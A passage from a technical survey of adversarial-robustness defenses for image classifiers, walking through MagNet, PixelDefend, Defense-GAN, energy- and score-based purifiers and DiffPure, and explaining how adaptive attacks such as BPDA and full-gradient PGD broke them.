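| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Random shift, retrained, with voting | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The third column shows the tradeoff that Gao and colleagues describe, with robustness rising when the random shift is added and falling again as the classifier adapts. The last column stays the same, so at this budget the random shift did not make any more inputs safe. It made the classifier wrong on some inputs that the attacker would have flipped anyway, and the robustness score rose because it leaves those inputs out. For a budget of 0.5 instead of 1, the same formulas give 69% for the undefended classifier and 64% for the retrained one with the random shift, so the defense does harm. An evaluator should check which inputs a paper's robust accuracy counts.

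Gao and colleagues also tested the tradeoff on Imagenette, using a ResNet-34 with 96.9% clean accuracy and votes over 500 draws. Robustness fell as they trained the network further on the defense's own output, as the theory predicts. The other results also fit the theory. Random resizing barely affected the networks it was applied to, so it offered little protection, and an attack with 200 steps, each needing little computation, defeated it. Sitawarin and colleagues' defense kept the most robustness on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy dropped by 14 points, and little on Imagenette, where clean accuracy dropped by 6. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets had different budgets and image sizes.

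The argument is weaker as a general rule. Training a classifier to ignore a transformation changes the classifier, and may make the classifier itself harder to fool. For example, a network that gives the same answer under heavy random noise may be more robust, and a vote over its answers on noisy copies of the input can even come with a proof of robustness. Invariance to small rotations or crops gives no such benefit, because an attacker's perturbation looks nothing like a rotation. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) supports this distinction. It found that several random defenses lost no robustness when converted into deterministic versions, so whatever protection they had came from something other than the random draws.

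In slides for the conference talk, Gao concedes that random cleaners still make black-box attacks harder. That may justify running one in front of a public service, although an attacker who can submit the same picture repeatedly gets a new random draw each time. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) still explains random defenses as protecting networks by making gradients unreliable. It proposes training networks on graphics processors running at reduced voltage, whose random errors act as noise. The network remains deterministic at test time, so an evaluator can attack it with ordinary PGD.

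## Testing projection onto a generative model: MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

JPEG compression, rounding and random crops process every picture the same way, regardless of its content. A generative model can clean more selectively by replacing an input with something similar that fits the training pictures. MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, built in 2017 and 2018, each use a different kind of model to do this. All three assume that an attack pushes the input off the data distribution, or off the data manifold, which is these papers' term for the thin region that ordinary pictures fill.

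### MagNet's detector and reformer

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used autoencoders, which are networks that learn to copy their input by way of a simpler internal representation. An autoencoder that has seen only clean pictures should copy those well and copy anything unusual badly. MagNet's detector measures the copying error

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

and rejects the picture if the error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold on clean pictures, so that on MNIST each detector wrongly rejects at most 0.1% of them. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x with those for ae(x). Pictures that pass go to the reformer, which replaces x with ae(x), on the theory that the copy lies closer to the manifold.

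MagNet needs little compute. Each of its CIFAR-10 autoencoders has only three convolutional layers, so the main extra computation is running the classifier on both the original picture and its reconstruction.

MagNet lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.6% to 86.8%. Against ten attacks computed without MagNet, it scored between 76.3% and 100%. These scores count a rejected adversarial example as a success, so MagNet could score higher on attacked pictures than on clean ones. On MNIST it scored above 99% on nine of ten attacks, but some of those attacks were very weak. For example, the fast gradient sign method changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the undefended network still classified 91.1% of those pictures correctly.

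Meng and Chen did not claim white-box robustness. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack through the reformer, accuracy fell to 0%, and they argued that any defense is a new classifier with its own adversarial examples. They proposed keeping the autoencoder's weights secret. They trained eight autoencoders, with a penalty for similarity, and picked one at random for each test. Adversarial examples built against one autoencoder almost always succeeded against it, but with the other seven the classifier was correct more than 90% of the time. Picking at random therefore gave about 80% accuracy, roughly the seven-in-eight chance of drawing a different autoencoder times 92%.

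### An attack through independent copies

Secret weights help only if examples built on other weights fail to transfer. Meng and Chen's test gave transfer little chance, because their attack used a single autoencoder and looked for the smallest change that would fool it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender used, and searched for one picture that got past all 32:

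minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ − Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ , −κ ) + d · Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ , 0 )

Z gives the classifier's raw scores, t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and Rⱼ and Dⱼ are the j-th copies of the reformer and the detector. The middle term falls until t outscores every other class by a margin κ through each reformer. The last term falls until every copied detector accepts the picture. Carlini and Wagner made their thresholds τⱼ stricter than the defender's, so a picture that passed the copies would usually pass the original too. The method resembles expectation over transformation, but averages over training runs instead of random crops.

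The attack produced a chosen wrong label on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. With MagNet, the average l2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. MagNet therefore made the attack slightly harder, but not enough to matter.

MagNet also failed against attackers unaware of it, the setting where it had looked strongest. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked only the undefended network. Keeping the l1 norm of the changes (the sum of their absolute values) small was enough to get their examples past MagNet on both datasets.

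Carlini and Wagner also tested a similar defense, APE-GAN, which trains a single network to turn adversarial examples back into clean-looking pictures. Backpropagating through that network gave the attack 100% success, with distortion rising from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. The attack also made the network enlarge the perturbation, from an average distance of 4.3 between the adversarial examples and the originals to 5.8 after cleaning.

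### PixelDefend's greedy search

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a model that can say how probable a picture is. A PixelCNN predicts the colour values one at a time, row by row, and multiplies the probabilities:

p(X) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Song and colleagues found that attacks with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale systematically lowered this probability, although the PixelCNN had never seen an attack. Their cleaner looks for the most probable picture near the input:

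maximize p(X*) subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

PixelDefend looks for the most probable picture whose values all lie within ε_defend of the submitted ones, with ε_defend set to 16 for CIFAR-10. This problem is intractable to solve exactly, and a standard gradient-based optimizer usually ended at pictures less probable than the one it was supposed to clean. PixelDefend therefore uses a greedy search. It starts in the top left corner and uses the PixelCNN to compute the probability of all 256 possible values, given the pixels it has already cleaned. It then takes the most probable value within 16 levels of the submitted one and moves on. For example, a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. If the most probable value overall is 131, the search chooses it. If it is 200, the search takes the most probable value within the range. It never revisits a choice, and the purified pictures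 remained somewhat less probable than clean ones.

PixelDefend cleans the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture one after another. Even with a fast implementation that reuses earlier calculations, it processed 3.6 pictures per second on one GPU, or about 46 minutes for the 10,000 test pictures.

PixelDefend lowered an ordinary ResNet's clean accuracy from 92% to 85% and raised its accuracy under the strongest attack, at a budget of 8, from 0% to 46%. The paper's headline figure of 70% comes from a ResNet trained on one-step adversarial examples, combined with a variant of PixelDefend that leaves an input unchanged if its probability is already above a threshold. An attacker can bypass this variant by finding a misclassified image above the threshold.

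The attacks behind these figures used the classifier's weights but not the cleaner. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole pipeline by backpropagating through every step of the greedy search. The gradient vanished, and after about 10 hours the attack had produced 100 pictures identical to the originals. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the pipeline are hard to find. But the attack never changed the pictures, so its failure doesn't show that.

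Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole pipeline with BPDA. The identity function is a natural stand-in for the cleaner, which moves no pixel value by more than 16 levels. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.031. This is not exactly comparable with the 46% because they used a different classifier, with 95% clean accuracy, and a newer PixelCNN. They also found that PixelDefend did not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust.

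BPDA is also much faster. At PixelDefend's published speed, 100 attack steps take about 28 seconds per picture, whereas the unsuccessful unrolled attack took about 6 minutes per picture.

### Defense-GAN's search for a latent code

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, went further and never let the classifier see the submitted picture. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short vector of random numbers z, the latent code, into a picture. A second network learns to tell those pictures from real ones, and G improves by fooling it. To clean an input x, Defense-GAN looks for the code whose picture is closest:

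z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖₂², over all z

The classifier then labels G(z*). The search takes L steps of gradient descent from each of R random starting points and keeps the best result. Restarts are needed because a single search often gets stuck at the wrong digit. With 100 steps, one start gave 70% clean accuracy on MNIST, ten gave 98% and twenty gave 99.7%. The main experiments used 200 steps and ten starts, which took about 0.7 seconds per 28-by-28-pixel image on a GPU.

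Samangouei and colleagues reported accuracies between 91.6% and 98.9% on MNIST for four classifiers under three white-box attacks. They thought gradient attacks would be difficult because the attacker has to backpropagate through all L of Defense-GAN's gradient descent steps, which takes too much computation as L grows.

Defense-GAN's own black-box results should have raised doubts about this. The black-box attacker ran the fast gradient sign method on a substitute classifier, trained from 150 pictures and the target's labels. The table compares this attack with its white-box version at the same budget of 0.3 and the same L and R. Each black-box figure is the lower of the results from two different substitutes. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small grey pictures of clothing.

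| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.8% | 91.4% | 87.9% | 47.9% |
| B | 95.6% | 88.4% | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| C | 98.9% | 92.2% | 89.6% | 48.7% |
| D | 98.0% | 91.6% | 87.5% | 40.1% |

The black-box attack did better than the white-box attack every time, by 26 to 47 points on Fashion-MNIST. Samangouei and colleagues blamed the defense's low scores against the black-box attack on the large budget, which makes the images hard even for people to recognize, but the white-box attack had the same budget. Athalye and colleagues point to a second warning sign, which is that the Carlini-Wagner attack caused at most 30% misclassification even with no limit on the size of the change.

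Samangouei and colleagues also argued that longer searches make the defense more robust, citing a rise in white-box accuracy for one classifier from 94.7% at L = 25 to 98.8% at L = 200. But a longer search gives the attacker a worse gradient, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. Under the black-box attack, which doesn't use the gradient of the search, accuracy peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600, although clean accuracy kept rising to 99.6%. Samangouei and colleagues explain that a long search starts to reproduce the perturbation along with the image.

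### Replacing the picture with its code

Athalye and colleagues found a way to avoid the search loop altogether. Suppose the attacker considers only pictures of the form x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the cleaner leaves its outputs alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

Then f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)). The right-hand side doesn't include the cleaner g, so the attacker can optimize z by ordinary backpropagation through h and f. This change of variable suits any cleaner that projects onto a known set.

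For Defense-GAN, h is the generator G. If the attacker submits G(z), the nearest picture that G can produce is G(z) itself, so a perfect projection would return it untouched. To attack a picture x, Athalye and colleagues started from the code that best reproduces x and solved

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where the loss ℓ is lower the closer the picture comes to being misclassified. This succeeded on every MNIST picture, in under a minute each. The average l2 distortion was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the classifier with no defense. So adversarial examples exist among the generator's own outputs, close to real digits, and a perfect projection would pass them straight on to the classifier.

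These examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN. It projects an image by taking a limited number of gradient steps from random starting points, so it usually returns a different image, which no longer gets the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the actual implementation with BPDA, as they had PixelDefend. They succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. The attack was allowed a large normalized distortion of 0.0051, which for 784 pixels is an l2 length of about 4.0, nearly three times what the undefended classifier needs on average. The 0% accuracy found for a perfect projection therefore does not apply to the real Defense-GAN, and the 55% found with BPDA is not evidence that its principle is partly sound.

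### Pairs of codes and the Robust Manifold Defense

The missing attack came in a 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017). They had independently devised nearly the same defense, called Invert and Classify, and then attacked it. Their version projects x onto the generator's outputs, rejects x if the projection is more than η away, and otherwise classifies the projection.

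Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, at most ε away, and the defense accepts both. Let G(z) and G(z′) be the two projections. Going from G(z) to x, then to x′, then to G(z′) covers a distance of at most η + ε + η. Any successful attack therefore implies a pair of codes whose pictures are close together but get different labels, and Jalal and colleagues search for such pairs directly:

maximize ℒ( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ) over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

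They call this the overpowered attack because neither picture has to resemble a real one. An exact solution would put an upper limit on the damage any real attack can do, even if the projection stops at a poor point. In practice, a gradient search finds only some of the pairs, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The attack reduced Invert and Classify to 0% accuracy.

Attacking Defense-GAN needs a real starting picture, so Jalal and colleagues fixed x and searched for one code:

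maximize E[ ℒ( f(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂), y ) ] over z, subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here y is the correct label and τ is a random vector, so the attack averages over shifts of length σ in random directions. The averaging probably explains why it worked where the simpler search over codes had failed. The real projection returns something near G(z), not G(z) itself, and a picture that is misclassified under random shifts is more likely to stay misclassified despite that error. Accuracy fell to 3% with the same budget that had previously left it at 55%. With the settings that Samangouei and colleagues recommended, it fell to 5%.

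The defense in the paper's title trains the classifier with the pair attack. One part of the optimization searches for pairs of codes that the classifier treats differently, and the other adjusts the classifier's weights to treat them alike while still fitting the training data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares this formulation to adversarial training with PGD. The search is easier than one over pixels because a code has far fewer dimensions than a picture. The method needs a good generator, because a poor one requires a larger η, which makes the training attacker unrealistically strong. Combined with ordinary adversarial training, it raised MNIST accuracy under PGD at an l2 budget of 1.5 from 91.88%, the previous best, to 96.26%. The gain came from training the classifier on attacks, not from the projection that Jalal and colleagues started with.

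### What on-manifold examples say about the hypothesis

Song and colleagues' measurements show that common attacks produce improbable pictures, but those attacks were designed only to fool the classifier and did not reward probable results. A picture can also be improbable without being hard to classify. Random noise of the same size as the attacks' changes made pictures improbable too, yet the undefended ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy pictures correctly, compared with 92% of clean ones.

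The adversarial examples among Defense-GAN's outputs are stronger evidence, because they show that an image can come directly from the learned model, lie near a real digit and still get the wrong label. They don't settle whether adversarial examples lie off the true distribution of handwritten digits. A generator is a continuous function of its code, so somewhere between a code for a 4 and a code for a 9 it must produce shapes that are neither, which few people write. Some of the successful attacks may use such shapes. This makes little difference to someone building a cleaner, because the cleaner has only the learned model to work with.

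The same problem affects cleaners that use no trained generator. *Fortified Networks* (2018) discusses one that fits a new convolutional network to each picture and keeps the network's output. This cleaner does not protect against perturbations that such a network can produce, and other researchers have shown that such perturbations exist.

Restricting the attacker to the generator's outputs raised the distortion needed on MNIST by 46%, so the hypothesis has some merit. Samangouei and colleagues hoped for more expressive generators, which would reproduce clean pictures better but would also reproduce more perturbations. If a generator could output every possible picture, a perfect projection would return each input unchanged.

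## Testing purification by energy-based and score-based models

Defense-GAN replaces the submitted picture with the closest one its generator can make. Energy-based and score-based purifiers instead change the submitted picture in many small steps, each toward pictures to which a learned model assigns higher probability. PixelDefend had the same goal, but it processed each pixel value once, in order, while these purifiers update all the values together as many times as the defender chooses. A gradient for the whole pipeline has to pass through every step, and the evaluations that reported the most robustness for these purifiers only approximated this gradient.

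### Energy, score and the Langevin step

An energy-based model is a network U that gives each picture a single number, its energy. The lower the energy, the more probable the picture:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

Z is the total over all possible pictures, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for images, but a purifier only needs to know which way to change a picture to make it more probable. That direction is the score function, the gradient of the log probability. Z is the same for every picture, so it drops out:

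s(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x) = −∇ₓ U(x)

Moving straight along the score would take every picture to the nearest low point of the energy. Langevin sampling also adds fresh random noise at each step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇ₓU(xₖ) + τ · zₖ

Here τ is the step size and zₖ is a new draw of Gaussian noise. The first change moves the picture toward lower energy, and the second adds the noise.

After enough steps, the distribution of the final picture approaches p, whatever the starting picture was. A long walk therefore erases the attacker's perturbation, but it would eventually erase the panda as well. In practice, a walk stays in one low-energy region for a long time before it crosses into another. If these regions match the classifier's classes, a walk of intermediate length can remove most of the perturbation while preserving the class.

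### Long-run Langevin sampling

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu tested this idea in *Stochastic Security*, using a small energy network in front of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Earlier energy-based models made realistic pictures in short sampling walks, but long walks produced oversaturated pictures that a classifier could not recognize. Hill and colleagues fixed this by finishing training with a simpler optimizer at a low learning rate, which kept pictures realistic after thousands of steps.

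They set τ to 0.01 and took 1,500 steps. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the noise alone would move each value by about 0.39 over that many steps, twelve times the attacker's limit of 8/255. Walks of 100 steps or fewer gave almost no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps.

The defense averages the classifier's raw scores over 150 separate walks to choose the final label, because some pictures changed label between runs when the average covered only about 10 walks. By the paper's timings, this takes about 20 seconds of GPU time per picture.

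Hill and colleagues' defense lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 84.1%. Against PGD computed on the classifier alone, accuracy was 78.9%. Their main attack combined the identity form of BPDA with EOT, using 50 steps, 15 walks per step and five restarts, and reduced accuracy to 54.9%. That is higher than the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Hill and colleagues described securing an ordinary classifier after training as "a long-standing open problem that this work resolves".

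### ADP adds noise once and follows a learned score

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, wanted the same effect in far fewer steps. Their defense, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), has no energy function and learns the score directly. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean picture x to get a noisy one x̃, and adjusts the network s so that

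x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) ≈ x

The score at a noisy picture therefore points toward the clean pictures that could have produced it. To purify an input, ADP adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 (about 64 levels on the 0 to 255 scale) and then follows the score without further noise:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αₜ₋₁ · s(xₜ₋₁)

It sets each step length α from how quickly the score changes along its own direction and stops early if the score becomes very small. It then averages the classifier's probabilities over 10 runs to make a prediction.

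Yoon and colleagues argued that the added noise "screens out" the much smaller perturbation. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, the noise has an l2 length of about 13.9, compared with at most 1.74 for a perturbation at 8/255. But the random noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions, while the perturbation lies along a single direction. In that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25, a seventh of the largest perturbation's length. Whether the noise hides the attack therefore depends on how much the score network removes along that direction.

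On CIFAR-10, ADP had 86.1% accuracy on clean images and about 70% under the identity form of BPDA with 15 draws per step. The table shows how both figures changed with the amount of noise.

| Noise (σ) | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.4% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.4% | 86.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
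| 0.40 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 69.7% |

The robustness that noise seems to add in the last column may come partly from a weaker attack. More noise moves the cleaned picture further from the submitted one, which weakens the identity attack, as it did for the JPEG variant Feature Distillation. An evaluation that uses only the identity attack can't separate this effect from a real gain in robustness.

Tests of ADP without the initial noise gave clearer evidence of a weak attack. Accuracy was 76.9% under BPDA but 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient by nudging all the pixel values at random and comparing the losses. As with thermometer encoding, the black-box attack lowered accuracy further, here by 29 points, which shows that the white-box attack, BPDA, was weak. Yoon and colleagues took the result as a reason to add noise, and with noise, accuracy under SPSA was 80.8%.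 That is weak support for adding noise, because fresh noise in every query also makes the loss comparisons unreliable.

They also tried adding noise only to pictures with a large score, because attacked pictures usually have larger scores than natural ones. This raised clean accuracy to 95.7%, and accuracy under the same BPDA attack was 69.9%. But they found that this difference in scores disappears when the attack moves the picture along the score while fooling the classifier.

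*PurSAMERE* (2026) points out another weakness of following the score. The score can be zero at a saddle point of the probability, or where the network has learned it wrongly, so a purifier can stall at a picture that is not especially probable. *PurSAMERE* proposes minimizing the expected reconstruction error around the picture instead.

### Gradients through the sampling

Lee and Kim (2023) noticed in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that ADP takes at most eight steps, few enough for an attacker to use ordinary backpropagation through the whole defense. Yoon and colleagues listed this attack in their paper, but their CIFAR-10 results for adaptive attacks do not include it.

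Lee and Kim ran PGD with full gradients for 200 steps, with 20 draws per step, on 512 test images, and accuracy fell to 33.5%. Their BPDA attack left accuracy at 66.9%, close to the figure in the original paper, so the larger drop came from the better gradient rather than a faulty copy of the defense. AutoAttack's variant for randomized defenses, given the same full gradients, left accuracy at 59.5%.

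The energy-based purifier was harder to attack this way because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of all 1,500 steps. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps with this method. They computed the exact gradient by saving only the image at each step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Hill had also led the work on the original defense.

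They trained a new energy model with the original structure but a smooth activation function, then attacked it on 510 CIFAR-10 pictures using 100 steps of PGD with 20 walks per step. The defense classified 43 of the attacked pictures correctly (8.4%) with one walk per prediction, and 31 (6.1%) when they averaged 50 walks. At the smaller l2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was about 42% in both cases.

The table compares the two attacks at 8/255. The last row gives Lee and Kim's results for an adversarially trained network with the same classifier architecture.

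| CIFAR-10 defense | Clean accuracy | Identity in place of the sampling | Exact gradient through the sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 85.7% | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| Smooth energy model, one walk | 75.9% | 44.1% | 8.4% |
| Smooth energy model, 50 walks averaged | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial training, no cleaner | 87.5% | not applicable | 66.0% |

### Why the identity worked on JPEG but not here

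In both cases the cleaned picture looks much like the submitted one, so g(x) ≈ x holds well enough. But the attacker needs a small change to the input to produce roughly the same change in the output, which g(x) ≈ x does not guarantee. JPEG's rounding meets this condition on average, because its output rises in steps that add up to one unit for every unit of input.

A long Langevin walk doesn't meet it. By the chain rule, the gradient through the walk contains one factor for each step:

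I − (τ²/2) · H(xₖ)

I is the identity matrix, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, which describes its curvature. Setting H to zero at every step gives the identity form of BPDA. The error at each step is tiny, but it compounds over 1,500 steps.

Suppose the energy along one direction forms a valley, (x − m)²/0.02, with its floor at m. With τ = 0.01, each step multiplies the distance from the floor by 0.995, so 0.05% of the attacker's push remains after 1,500 steps. Suppose the energy along another direction curves downward equally sharply, forming a ridge between two valleys. Each step then multiplies the distance from the top by 1.005. Over 1,500 steps, that would multiply the distance by nearly 1,800, so the picture slides off the ridge long before the walk ends, and the side it lands on can decide the label.

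The attacker should therefore ignore the first direction and push along the second. The exact gradient multiplies the classifier's gradient by 0.0005 in the first direction and by a very large number in the second. The identity multiplies both by 1, so most of the attacker's budget can go into changes that the walk erases. Real energy functions are much less regular, but they also have valleys and ridges.

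Hill and colleagues had measured how fast nearby walks separate and found their sampler just inside the chaotic range, where small differences grow exponentially. They concluded that chaos protects against BPDA because informative gradients cannot pass through it. The evidence supports their conclusion for BPDA, but an attacker who can compute which differences will grow can exploit the growth.

### Exact gradients and networks with corners

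Even an exact gradient can mislead an attacker, as the original energy model shows. Its activation function, the leaky ReLU, consists of two straight lines that meet at a corner, so the energy is piecewise linear and its slope changes only at the boundaries between pieces. H is therefore zero everywhere except at those boundaries, and every factor in the chain rule equals the identity. Du and colleagues point out that this makes PGD with exact gradients the same attack as the identity form of BPDA.

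The energy surface still has valleys and ridges, but they are made of creases, which the derivative misses just as it misses the jumps in JPEG's rounding. Du and colleagues therefore trained a model whose activation function has a rounded corner. They tested the original network only with BPDA, which left it with 53.5% accuracy, close to the 54.9% that Hill and colleagues had reported.

Du and colleagues compare their 6.1% with the original 54.9%, but those figures come from different networks. It is fairer to compare results within the smooth network, where accuracy fell from 49.8% to 6.1%. Nobody in these studies broke the original network. Its score under BPDA is no reason to trust it, since the smooth network scored nearly as well under the same attack. An evaluator could run the original network forward and use the smooth activation's second derivatives on the backward pass, which applies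 BPDA only to the corners of the original activation. An evaluator could also build adversarial examples on the smooth network and test them on the original. Du and colleagues leave non-smooth networks to future work.

*Stochastic Security* had reported a related problem in two earlier energy-based defenses, IGEBM and JEM. Their designers had attacked them by backpropagating through the sampling, but PGD on the classifier alone was as effective or much more effective. Hill and colleagues suspected that the second derivatives were hampering the attack through the sampling, which should have been stronger.

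### Other defenses that compute at test time

Purifiers belong to a wider group of defenses that run an optimization or an iterative procedure on each input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues tested a range of these defenses on image classification in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). None significantly improved on defenses that stay fixed after training, and some added computation while weakening the network they were protecting.

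Lee and Kim's results include an example of each kind of failure. SODEF adds a block that solves a differential equation, so that nearby inputs settle at the same stable point. Under AutoAttack, the underlying network scored 53.7% on its own and 49.3% with SODEF when the attack backpropagated through the block directly. DISCO comes closer to cleaning the input, because it predicts a clean colour for every pixel. It scored 47.2% under BPDA and 0% under full gradients.

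ADP did better than either by this standard, because the classifier it protects scores 0% without it. But its score of 33.5% is about half of what adversarial training achieves with the same architecture, and each prediction needs 10 purification runs. The gap is smaller at an l2 budget of 0.5, where ADP scores 73.3% and the best adversarially trained network of that size in Lee and Kim's comparison, trained with extra data, scores 85.1%.

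## Building a diffusion purifier and choosing its noise level

ADP adds noise to a picture once and then follows a learned score, but its network doesn't take the remaining noise level as an input. A diffusion model does, and it learns to denoise at every level from almost clean to pure noise. People mostly use such models to generate images from pure noise. A purifier instead adds some noise to the submitted picture and runs only the last part of the denoising process.

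Nie, Guo and colleagues built DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this kind, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time, according to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023).

### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

Time t runs from 0 (a clean picture) to 1 (pure noise), and pixel values lie on a scale from −1 to 1. The picture at time t is

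x(t) = √α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α(t) falls from 1 to almost 0, so the picture fades as the noise grows. The usual schedule raises the noise rate β(t) in a straight line from 0.1 to 20, which gives

α(t) = exp(−0.1t − 9.95t²)

Many implementations divide this into 1,000 steps, so 100 steps correspond to t = 0.1.

To train the model, one takes a clean picture, picks a random t, adds the noise and asks a network to predict the noise from the result. The network's prediction also gives the score at that noise level:

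s(x, t) = −(predicted noise) / √(1 − α(t))

Removing noise means going back in time in small steps of size h:

x(t − h) = x(t) + ½β(t)h · [x(t) + 2s(x(t), t)] + √(β(t)h) · z

The x(t) inside the brackets reverses the fading, and the score term removes noise. The last term adds a little noise z so that the result is a random choice among the many clean pictures that could have produced the same noisy one. With a perfect score and very small steps, this process turns noisy pictures into clean ones distributed exactly like the training data.

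### The DiffPure algorithm

1. Noise the submitted picture to a chosen time t*. The formula for x(t) does this in one calculation.
2. Run the reverse equation from t* back to 0 in steps of 0.001.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs any training on attacks, and Nie and colleagues used published models for both.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure sets t* to 0.1. This scales the pixel values to 95% of their original size and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 on the −1 to 1 scale, or about 41 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker can change each value by at most 8 levels, or about 0.06 on the −1 to 1 scale, so it is hard to tell from a single noisy pixel whether the attacker changed it.

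### What DiffPure's theorem guarantees

Nie and colleagues proved that noising brings clean and attacked pictures closer together. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean pictures after noising to time t, and qₜ the same for adversarial ones. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(pₜ‖qₜ) measures how different two distributions are, in units called nats, and is 0 only if they are identical. The theorem is

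∂D(pₜ‖qₜ)/∂t ≤ 0

with equality only if the distributions are already the same. They concluded that the added noise "washes out" the perturbation, and that some t* makes the divergence as small as one likes.

The same theorem holds for any two distributions, including pictures of cats and pictures of dogs. It therefore can't show that the perturbation disappears before the class does. It also doesn't give the size of the divergence at a particular t*, but that is easy to bound. A noised picture follows a Gaussian distribution around its faded original, so for one picture and a perturbation δ the divergence is

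α(t) · ‖δ‖² / (2 · (1 − α(t)))

The average of this quantity over pictures is also an upper bound on the divergence in the theorem. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255, the bound at t* = 0.1 is about 52 nats.

By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of D nats lets the probability of any answer differ by at most √(D/2) between the two cases. For 52 nats this bound is 5.1, which guarantees nothing because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Limiting the difference to 10 percentage points would take a divergence of 0.02 nats, and so a t* of about 0.75, which would fade the picture to 6% of its strength.

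Comparing the perturbation with the noise pixel by pixel is misleading, as it was with ADP. After fading, a full-budget perturbation has a length of about 3.3, ten times the noise's standard deviation along the same direction. Someone who had both the clean and the attacked picture could tell which one a noised copy came from, with less than one error in a million. The diffusion model doesn't have the clean picture, so purification may still work, but only because of what the model has learned about pictures.

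Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism in *ADBM*. DiffPure relies on the noised clean and adversarial distributions being close, but they argue that the two often remain noticeably different, so they retrain the diffusion model on attacked pictures.

Nie and colleagues also bounded the distance between the purified picture and the clean one:

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α(t*) − 1) · C + γ(t*) · C′

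C depends on the number of pixels, C′ on the largest score, and γ(t*) is half the noise rate added up from 0 to t*. Every term after the first grows with t*, so they use the bound to argue for a small t*. The bound is very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone is at least 27, while the longest perturbation within the budget is about 3.5. As Li and colleagues note, the bound is also never below ‖δ‖, so it can't show that purification brings a picture closer to the original.

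### How much noise to add

A simple case shows why t* involves a tradeoff. Suppose that along some direction ordinary pictures follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ₀. An appendix by Nie and colleagues works out the reverse process for this case, and it follows from their solution that the share of an attacker's shift that survives purification, on average, is

α(t*) σ₀² / (α(t*) σ₀² + 1 − α(t*))

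| Spread of ordinary pictures along the direction (σ₀) | t* = 0.05 | t* = 0.1 | t* = 0.2 | t* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 68% | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 99% | 97% | 89% | 72% |

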